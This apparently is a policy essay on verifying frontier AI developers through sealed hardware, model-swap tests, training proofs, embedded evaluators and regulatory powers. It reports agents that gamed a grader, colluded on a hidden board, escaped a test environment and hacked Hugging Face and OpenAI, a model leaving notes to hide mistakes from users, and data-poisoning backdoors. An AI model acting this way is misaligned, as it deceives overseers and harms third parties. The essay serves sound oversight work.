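*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a larger trial, in which the think tank Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters, in sealed mode on eight GPUs. A tool let an evaluator read the model's internal activity. Sealing the machine slowed this work by about 33%, compared with about 7% for ordinary use of the model. Most of the extra delay came from the tool making the processor send its instructions to the GPUs one at a time over an encrypted link, which better software could partly fix. McCann-Sayles and Verma work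 for Tinfoil, which sells the sealed environment, so they have an interest in the result. But the trial suggests that evaluators could get some white-box access to very large models without a copy of the weights. This may not yet be possible for the largest models. FAR.AI, which co-hosted a conference on these methods in May 2026, writes in *AViD Workshop 2026* that current systems usually can't handle models whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

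The overseer also has to trust that the chip's maker guards its keys and made no serious design mistakes. In 2025 researchers published physical attacks that defeated the protections of widely used secure processors. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out that Nvidia, which makes most of the GPUs that AI companies use, excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what its H100 chip is meant to withstand. That exclusion is reasonable for a bank that rents a cloud server and worries about hackers, but it is a much bigger problem for an overseer, because the developer may own the building the chips are in. Enclosures that record tampering would help, as would keeping the machines in a data centre the developer doesn't own.

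### Recognising a swapped model by its answers

Proofs and attestation need the developer's cooperation, but anyone with a customer account can collect answers without that cooperation and test whether they come from the advertised model.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treat verifying which model a service runs as a standard statistical problem. The tester sends each prompt many times to both the service and a trusted copy of the model, because a model's answers to the same prompt can vary. If the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain, the service is probably running something else. The test takes a few hundred or a few thousand queries.

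This kind of test works well against crude model swaps but poorly against careful ones. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists ways a dishonest provider can avoid detection. The provider can serve a compressed version of the right model, recognise test questions and use the right model for those, or send only some requests to a cheaper one. Song cites the paper's finding that tests like Gao's fail when a provider swaps 20% of answers or fewer.

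*API-TAIL* (2026) improves on this by looking for individual answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to produce. Its dataset of 143,955 responses includes some from 26 honest services running two open models. The test wrongly flagged an honest service at most 6.9% of the time. When a provider swapped 10% of its answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

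That is good progress, but a regulator could not act on an alarm alone. If 50 of 1,000 services cheated in this way, then at the worse of those two rates the test would flag about 35 of them and about 66 honest services, so roughly two in three alarms would be false. A second test on fresh answers would clear most of the honest services.

A pass is also weak evidence that a provider is serving the model it claims to serve. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao's test to unofficial resellers of well-known models and found that one reseller's versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers statistically different from the official ones. But the paper warned against treating a pass as proof, because the test covers only the answers it samples.

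These studies compared the service with either open weights or the developer's official product. An overseer who suspects the developer itself can rely on neither if the weights are secret, because the official product is also in doubt. The overseer could instead have an evaluator save many answers during an authorised test and later compare them with the public service's answers. Even then, an honest change to the system prompt could look like a new model.

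### Checking how a developer trained its model

A fingerprint can show whether the finished weights have changed, but not how they were trained. An overseer may also want to know whether the training data included the test answers, or whether somebody planted a backdoor, which inspecting the weights can't rule out.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) aims to let a developer prove which data produced a given set of weights. In earlier schemes, called proof-of-learning, the developer saved checkpoints during training so that a checker could repeat the training between two of them and compare the results. A developer that left incriminating files out of its records would then struggle to explain how the remaining files had produced the model.

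Choi and colleagues proposed that the developer commit in advance to the random seed used in training, so that it can't try many seeds and keep a convenient one. They also added a way to test whether the developer used the documents it lists. A model temporarily overfits to its training data, so a checkpoint predicts a document unusually well if the model has just trained on it. In their experiments, these procedures caught every known attack on proof-of-learning, but a developer could still invent a new one. GPUs also make exact comparison difficult, because adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different results. The checker therefore has to allow some mismatch, and a developer can cheat within that margin.

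Replaying part of a training run takes about as much computing as the original and requires giving the checker access to the data and checkpoints. Zero-knowledge proofs would keep both secret but take far more computing. Xia and colleagues report that one system, VeriLoRA, takes two to four minutes to prove a single step of light fine-tuning on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving a three-month training run would take the same machines about 250 years.

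*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this by proving only that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs that an auditor chose. The work needed to produce the proof doesn't depend on how long the training took. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the measured part of a proof on 512 tokens took 131 seconds. The paper's title calls this a proof of training, but it is closer to a verified test result because it doesn't show which documents the developer trained the model on.

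### How many records to check

Nobody can read every document in a large training set or prove every reply, so most checks rely on random samples. If a fraction *f* of the records is bad and the overseer checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one bad record is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If 1% of records are false, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. When the fraction of false records, *f*, is small, reaching that probability takes roughly 3/*f* checks.

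| Bad records | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 250 in 10 million | About 120,000 |
| 250 in 1 billion | About 12 million |

The last two rows use the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in Anthropic's experiment. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that this number stayed roughly constant, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a percentage of the data. If the number is constant, a larger training set gives the overseer more to read, since the overseer always has to read about 1.2% of the documents, while the attacker needs no more poisoned documents than before. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters,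 so the number may not stay constant for much larger models.

The table's figures also depend on readers recognising every bad document they check. If they notice only one in ten, 1.2 million checks are needed instead of 120,000. Random checks therefore work well for testing a claim such as "fewer than 1% of our incident reports are wrong" but poorly for testing "nobody tampered with the data".

It also matters who draws the sample. Song's guarantee covers only cheating that corrupts at least half of the computation. Ten random checks would catch that 99.9% of the time, but Song requires 315. In many proof systems, the prover's own computer derives the "random" choice from its commitment, so a cheating developer can make trivial changes and try again until the sample misses the bad parts. Song allows for about 18 billion billion attempts. Song notes that the same manipulation takes 12.5 milliseconds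 with *Seal, Then Sample* unless the random choice comes from outside. When an outside party supplies the seed in Song's own system, 153 checks are enough for a somewhat weaker guarantee. Similarly, an auditor inspecting a filing cabinet should choose which files to read, and only after the developer has fixed its contents.

### What is in use, and what it can't settle

Secure hardware is already in commercial use. According to noze, the machines behind Google's Private AI Compute service receive their credentials only after their attestation matches Google's internal reference values. This helps protect against intruders, but Google chooses the reference values, so an outside overseer would still depend on Google to explain which model they represent. Swap tests don't require anyone's permission, and researchers already run them on commercial services.

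Zero-knowledge proofs of large models and checks of training records are both still at the research stage. The start-up Attestable raised $20 million in August 2026 and reports proving 53 tokens per second from a 31-billion-parameter model, but noze found no public code that would let an outsider repeat the measurement. Mint's *What is FlashProve?* reports that Anthropic has announced no plan to use FlashProve in its own products, and the published tests used Meta's model. FlashProve's users also have to trust its tools to some extent. Its team proved the protocol's security in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. The team supplies two separately written verifiers, which agreed on every test proof.

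If these methods worked perfectly, an overseer could be confident that the developer released the model it had tested and that the evaluator's agreed test program ran. This would have prevented the confusion over Llama 4, because the leaderboard and public versions would have had different fingerprints. These methods would not show that the test measured the right danger, or that the developer published the tests that went badly.

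A matching fingerprint would not show that the model is safe. Volkswagen's emissions-cheating cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road, so a chip that signed a fingerprint of that software would have reported a match on every journey. A model that behaves better when it detects a test would also pass an identity check. Evaluators still have to find such behaviour through testing and investigation, and a fingerprint can then show whether their findings apply to the model customers are using.

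## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

Much of what a developer does with a model happens before any customer can use it, so an outsider who wants to investigate that work has to do so inside the company. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works there with access to non-public systems and staff. Until 2026, most outsiders tested models from outside the company, often just before release. An attack by OpenAI's own agents was a major reason this changed.

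### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped a closed test environment during cybersecurity tests and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. According to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times report republished by The Indian Express, OpenAI had accidentally given more than 1,000 agents impossible tasks. The agents found a trick that earned a passing score, then wrongly believed that the grading system would fail them for cheating. They used a hidden message board to share ways of spying on the grading system. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but roughly 700 of them coordinated, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). They hacked through several systems over two months without anyone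 realising, and got into a cluster of OpenAI's own computers.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this problem because it arose much earlier in development. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. But testing one checkpoint from outside doesn't show what hundreds of copies will do together on the company's own machines.

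TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that many safety researchers think permanent outside observers could have prevented the attack. That is possible, but OpenAI's own staff missed it for two months, so a few more people might have missed it too. A better reason to let outsiders in is that they may be free to publish what they find. Two OpenAI employees had reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring months before the attack. An evaluator who found the same problem could have told the public, if their contract allowed it.

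### Six days in OpenAI's offices

OpenAI invited three researchers to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names them as Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI first offered them two days, starting on 29 July, then asked them back twice, for six days in all. They could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices.

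OpenAI also limited the outside evaluators to the week of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's own 38-page report covered the full two months, but in less depth than METR's 91-page report. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thinks the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI had dealt with it. Even if OpenAI withheld nothing from the week of the attack, it chose which part of the incident outsiders could check, though that week was a natural place to start because the attack had damaged another company.

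Cotra said that the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" during the visits, and that they only learned on the last day how the agents had organised themselves. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, they would probably have published a seriously incomplete account without knowing it.

They also had too much to read. OpenAI shared more than 1,000 transcripts, which the researchers described as extremely long. Three people working twelve hours a day for six days have about 13 minutes per transcript. The researchers therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack.

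Wijk said the main problem with this analysis was that it was "very credulous". The AI readers were often swayed by the reasoning of the agents they were investigating, and the agents' private vocabulary confused them. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation". The researchers did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but wrote that they were "not confident we would have detected it".

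Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage from the AI readers this time, though he thinks that will probably change. For now, credulity is the more practical worry because it predictably biases the findings towards the attackers' own account of what they were doing. Investigators can estimate this bias by reading a random sample of transcripts themselves and counting the AI's mistakes. They could also have a model from another developer read the same logs, for the same reason that Wheeler's second compiler had to come from an unrelated source. OpenAI would have to agree to let a competitor's model see its records, which might be difficult.

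METR had asked for more than this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR proposed that developers log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. It also wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. A week of logs can show what the agents did and how they reasoned about it, but investigators have to examine the training to find out which part of it made the agents act that way.

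OpenAI said it had supported the publication of METR's report and would use what it learned to support future investigations better. OpenAI deserves credit for this, because few companies would have let outsiders publish 91 pages about such an embarrassing failure.

### The monitoring pilot

The same summer, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. According to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the two could use OpenAI's internal code and documents and talk to some of its technical staff from 21 July to 11 August. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

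OpenAI received a 61-page private report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, from which OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions, although they had been able to in some earlier work. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed these in the safeguards it uses, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

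These terms suited a pilot meant mainly to help OpenAI improve its monitoring. An escort and a company laptop reduce the risk of leaks, and OpenAI had little reason to interfere with people who were finding bugs for it. The same terms would be poorly suited to checking whether OpenAI was telling the truth, because a developer that supplies the laptop may be able to see what the evaluator is looking for.

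The rule about redactions is harder to defend. Readers who know that a developer has removed two pages can allow for the gap and ask why, but if they can't tell whether anything is missing, they have to suspect selective disclosure in every such summary, even the complete ones. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent. The summary also described the monitoring system as it was on or before 21 July, three months earlier, and OpenAI had been expanding the system even while METR and Redwood tested it.

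### From the September pledges to the November agreements

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI companies to control the pace of development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day, calling it "employee-like access", but neither term specifies which employees' level of access the evaluators would have.

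On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they promised to monitor their systems' abilities and behaviour and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, and it is much easier to satisfy than Altman's pledge because an auditor could assess a company's safety practices from documents and a few meetings.

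OpenAI announced agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He thinks the agreements plausibly do fulfill those commitments, but worries that the omission means OpenAI is quietly retreating from the pledge.

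| Evaluator | What it will examine | Access to staff | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest names | Two reports, after redaction, with an account of its own limits |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI's list of METR's access covers models and records, not interviews | Findings, after redaction |
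| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Findings, after redaction |
| Goodfire | The internal activity of models during training | Embedded researchers work for OpenAI's research staff | Lessons, as the work goes on |

Apollo Research has the most detailed terms. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for a team of six to spend four months inside OpenAI testing four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. This is a good design because any of the four claims could turn out to be false.

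Assessing the first claim requires access to more than the finished model. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, lists relevant training code and data, checkpoints from the middle of training, and records of models' reasoning and rewards. It also mentions OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that told future versions to hide mistakes from users. Someone who tested only the released model might never learn of such notes. But Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

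METR's main assessment concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Within one very large training run, METR will choose its own priorities and design its own experiments. It can sample checkpoints, alerts from OpenAI's monitors, and records of the model's attempts. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed in October. There was only preliminary agreement on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

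Transluce's task is narrower but useful, because it will look for what OpenAI misses in its own tests of alignment (whether a model does what its developers and users intend). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) gives the length of only one of the four agreements, Apollo's, and describes Goodfire's as the vaguest.

Goodfire studies what happens inside models, and OpenAI says its own researchers will be the main audience for Goodfire's findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an overseer shouldn't count it as an independent check.

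### How Apollo's rule on company attestation works

Apollo has two ways to publish what OpenAI's employees tell it. One is company attestation, in which a developer formally states that something is true.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo over lunch that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in October. Apollo can't publish that on the engineer's word. It can check the monitoring logs for a gap and, if it finds one, report it as its own finding. If the logs don't show whether the monitor was off, Apollo can ask OpenAI to attest that it was. Apollo may publish that statement or, if OpenAI declines to give one, say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

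The rule has some merit. Employees can be wrong, and Sutskever's memo about Altman showed how easily a second-hand story can be mistaken for evidence. Attestation also gives regulators and courts a statement they can later hold the company to. An employee may speak more freely if the evaluator can't simply publish the conversation.

However, an attestation still rests on the developer's word, so it isn't verification. The rule is also weakest when staff never kept the logs or deleted them. An overseer needs the engineer's account most in those cases, because it may be the only evidence, but OpenAI can keep it out of the report by declining to attest.

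Readers can still learn something from a refusal, but how much depends on how many attestations Apollo requested, which they may not know. If OpenAI declined two of 20 requests, there could be mundane explanations, but readers should be more concerned if it declined two of three. Apollo could publish the number of requests and refusals, with a general description of the subject of each.

Redactions raise a similar problem, which Apollo's terms handle better than the summer pilot's did. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for this simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Readers will still have to trust Apollo about any conclusion published without its evidence.

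### Whether this is employee-like access

An evaluator with employee-like access can use the same systems and records as an employee working on the same question, and can talk to the same colleagues. METR described something close to this in October, saying that evaluators would ideally have an employee's access to code and infrastructure, including the training code.

Critics say OpenAI's agreements fall well short of that standard. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She said that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything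 substantive. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety staff OpenAI fired in October, called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back.

The approved list is the most damaging restriction. Von Arx says that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, but the employee who knows about a blind spot may well be someone nobody thought to put on the list. Employees with serious complaints are also the least likely to want the company told before they talk to an evaluator.

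OpenAI's Lama Ahmad replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to the safety claims being assessed. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, said there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. The company added that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list.

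Protecting trade secrets is a fair reason for some of the limits, since a company's Slack will contain many that have nothing to do with safety. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee now at the AI Now Institute, points out that outsiders inspect nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property. As a compromise, OpenAI could open only the channels where staff discussed the training run that METR is assessing.

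Raila is only half right about standards, because some already existed, though none that anyone could make OpenAI follow. Two months earlier, more than 100 people, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its five conditions require evaluators to be independent of the developer, come from several organisations with different expertise, be free to discuss their methods and terms openly, be protected from retaliation, and have the access of a highly privileged employee. The Forum also points to a more detailed standard, AEF-1, which a few evaluators had begun to use.

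OpenAI's agreements do well on the second condition, because the four organisations use different methods and three of them have long records of testing AI. They meet the other conditions only partly. The Forum would allow redactions only if they are temporary and protect interests such as privacy, security and intellectual property. It also wants candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff, which are difficult if OpenAI decides which staff are relevant.

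As part of the third condition, the Forum wants evaluators to be able to speak promptly to a developer's board without executives filtering what they say. This deserves more attention than it has had. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee depends mainly on executives' briefings, and six people from Apollo with four months of notes would give it another source of information.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published six weeks before the agreements, warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Apollo's pilot follows the paper's advice to test specific claims, but it is less clear whether anyone will act on the results. A four-month evaluation can easily finish after the developer has begun training the next model, so a report delivered only at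 the end may come too late to change much.

On an ordinary reading, Altman has not yet fulfilled his pledge. He gave no date and OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it is too early to call the pledge broken. Mowshowitz's response seems about right. He is glad that OpenAI did this voluntarily, but he insists that it isn't what Altman promised.

### What the other developers have agreed to

OpenAI has attracted most of the criticism, partly because it has published terms to criticise. TecnoAndroid describes OpenAI as apparently the first company to put embedded evaluators into practice. That is a little unfair to Anthropic, which has METR staff embedded.

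Google, Meta and xAI have committed to less. The Forum's letter cites posts by Elon Musk and by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, among the calls for embedding outside organisations, but those posts aren't binding. None of the three appears to have announced an agreement that gives embedded evaluators a defined task.

Google and Meta took part in an earlier exercise with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which documents 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

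| Developer | Signed the White House Accord | Shared internal models with METR in early 2026 | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Four organisations, on differing terms |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | METR staff |
| Google | Yes | Yes | None announced, it seems |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | None announced, it seems |
| xAI | Yes, as SpaceXAI | No | None announced, it seems |

METR examined all four companies at once and plans to do so again periodically, whether or not any company is about to release a model. A company that dropped out would stand out, and this is one of the few sources of pressure on developers that don't depend on the law, although it has not yet led xAI to take part.

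### Who pays, chooses, edits and ends the work

People usually suspect that money will bias outside evaluators. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. Apollo Research keeps staff off an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company. The Forum would rule out any payment that depends on the findings, and any other significant business between the evaluator and the company. Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI would have trouble meeting the last requirement.

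METR depends on OpenAI even though it refuses payment, because it can't do this work without access that only OpenAI can give. METR acknowledged in a footnote to its Hugging Face report that its work depends on "strong working relationships with companies". Suppose an evaluator hopes for ten more invitations from a developer, and thinks a harsh report would add 20 percentage points to the chance of never being invited back. By publishing the harsh report, it would lose two invitations on average, and it can work this out without anyone at the developer making a threat.

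METR has more freedom with models whose weights are public. Its list of past assessments marks those of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen "No company involvement". For the most capable closed models, the developer chooses the evaluator. OpenAI chose well in November, and Mowshowitz calls all four evaluators good picks. But a developer could also choose lenient evaluators, and outsiders can't compare the reports it got with those that the organisations it passed over would have written.

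Evaluators who compete for access may also accept terms they think are inadequate. Conrad Stosz chairs the AI Evaluator Forum and is head of governance at Transluce. He and Transluce's chief executive both signed the letter asking for the same access as senior employees, and two months later Transluce agreed to work with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI had approved in advance. This was probably sensible for Transluce, since some access is better than none. It also shows how little bargaining power an evaluator has on its own, even one that helped write the standard.

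The terms governing control over the editing of evaluators' reports have improved. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post because METR had received sensitive information under a confidentiality agreement. Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI request redactions but not the removal of unfavorable findings, and Apollo can describe how redactions affect its conclusions. Legal review makes sense when a document might reveal a trade secret, but it is harder to see why a communications team should have to approve an independent finding.

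The developer has most of the power to end the work. OpenAI will decide whether a second phase follows the first and who takes part in it. It can also make an evaluator's job harder without changing the contract. It may have done so, whatever its reasons, when it fired Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. The Forum asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. An evaluator with secure funding could survive losing a developer's goodwill, but it would still need another way to get access to the company.

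### What financial auditing can teach

Companies have long let outside financial auditors inspect their private records, and they also choose and pay those auditors. This arrangement failed at Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits.

Enron's auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. Andersen had staff working permanently in Enron's offices and better access to the company than any evaluator has had to an AI developer. It also had a great deal to lose by upsetting Enron, which in 2000 paid it $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. In early 2001 Enron complained about Carl Bass, an expert at Andersen who had objected to some of Enron's accounting, and Andersen took him off Enron matters. When regulators began to investigate later that year, Andersen employees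 destroyed many Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then Andersen had almost ceased to exist.

Embedding evaluators in an AI company can make them less independent as well as better informed. People who share an office with a client for years, and want to stay there, may come to see its problems as the client does.

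Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board sets rules for auditors, inspects the largest audit firms every year and can fine or bar auditors that do bad work. Before then the profession had largely policed itself. Fees on public companies and brokers fund the board, so no single company can punish it by withholding money. The act also barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and made independent directors, rather than executives, responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor.

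Much of this would transfer easily to AI. OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trust could choose the evaluators. A developer could stop buying other services from the organisations that assess it. Another body could examine the evaluators' work, which would help answer O'Neill's question about who guards the guardians.

Developers could easily copy another rule of American auditing. A public company that replaces its auditor has to announce it within four business days and disclose any recent serious disagreements between them. The former auditor then states in a public letter whether it accepts the company's account. The company can still dismiss an auditor who asks awkward questions, but not quietly. A developer could promise today to announce the end of any embedded evaluation and to let the evaluator comment.

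AI evaluation differs from financial auditing in several ways. Accountants have detailed rules about what counts as revenue or debt, so an auditor can say that a company's books follow them. AI evaluators have no similar rules for judging whether a model is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to infer much from test results about a model's behaviour outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that the results get less reliable as the tests move from a single model to many agents acting together, and called the situation "a mess". An AI evaluator can honestly report what it examined and found, but a developer would be wrong to present that report as a certificate of safety.

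Financial auditors can check a company's records against records held by others. If a company claims to have $10 million in a bank, the auditor writes to the bank to confirm it. An AI developer holds most of the evidence about its own model, so an evaluator who suspects a missing log has no outside party to ask. Cloud companies are a partial exception, because if a developer rents its chips, the owner of the data centre could confirm how much computing the developer used. This would make a large undisclosed training run harder to hide.

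Evaluators also have far fewer potential clients than auditors. A big audit firm has thousands of clients, so it can usually lose one without serious harm, although Enron was extremely important to Andersen's Houston office. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so an evaluator that falls out with two of them may have lost half its potential clients.

The largest difference is that a company can't sell shares to the American public without audited accounts. If it replaces a difficult auditor, it has to find another, and every respectable firm will ask for roughly the same access. OpenAI could turn away all four of its evaluators next year and keep selling its models.

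## What governments can compel a developer to show

OpenAI can turn its evaluators away because it chose to give them access. A government doesn't need the developer's permission, but how much it can see depends on which of four powers it has: requiring the developer to write reports, demanding records that already exist, testing the system itself, or making the developer hire an independent auditor. Reports depend most on the developer's honesty. Existing records, such as old emails and test logs, are harder to make look better afterwards, but a government has to know enough to ask for the right ones.

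### Who holds which power

The main laws are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The AI Act's requirements for companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

| Power | Who holds it | From | Over which developers | Maximum penalty |
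|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require reports | European Commission | 2 August 2026 | Makers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most advanced | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| | California | 1 January 2026 | Mainly those with revenue above $500 million and very large models | $1 million per violation |
| | New York | 1 January 2027 | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
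| Demand documents | European Commission | 2 August 2026 | Makers of general-purpose models | As for EU reports |
| | State attorneys general | Long-standing | Any company they suspect of breaking state consumer law | A court order, and punishment for defying it |
| Test the system | European Commission | 2 August 2026 | Makers of general-purpose models | As for EU reports |
| Require an independent audit | No US federal agency | Bills pending | The largest developers, under the main bills | None yet |

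SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. Few outsiders would otherwise hear about those risks. A developer that redacts a published document must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. These rules on redaction are better than the terms of OpenAI's summer monitoring pilot, which did not let evaluators independently disclose redactions.

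Developers must report a critical safety incident to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. Under California's law, SB 53, a loss of control is a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring is also a critical incident, but only if it happens outside tests designed to elicit such deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, so SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack.

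The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill written in response to that attack, has a similar gap. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order that a dangerous system be slowed or stopped. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

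A power to demand documents is more flexible because officials can ask about things legislators did not foresee. The European Commission's *Article 91* power covers the developer's technical documentation and any other information the Commission needs to judge whether the developer is obeying the EU AI Act. The Commission first used the power in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some requests concerned security, monitoring and independent outside evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

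In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by their models. Formal proceedings could follow in December or January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' answers.

American attorneys general rely on older consumer protection laws, which apply to every company, including AI developers. In August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) ordered OpenAI to appear with records about the July intrusion. But an attorney general normally has to suspect a violation before investigating, and by then the harm has often already happened.

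The European Commission has much stronger powers to test models than evaluators have obtained by agreement, and OpenAI's November agreements offer nothing comparable. Under *Article 92*, the Commission can examine a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under the detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can ask for the weights, the source code, the machines that run the model and "all levels of access granted to employees". It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

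However, the European Commission can test a model only to check whether the developer is complying when documents are not enough to tell, or to investigate Europe-wide risks. It does not appear to have ordered a test yet, and it calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice". Neither article mentions interviewing staff, so an evaluator could have all of a model's weights and still not hear from an engineer who knows which logs are missing.

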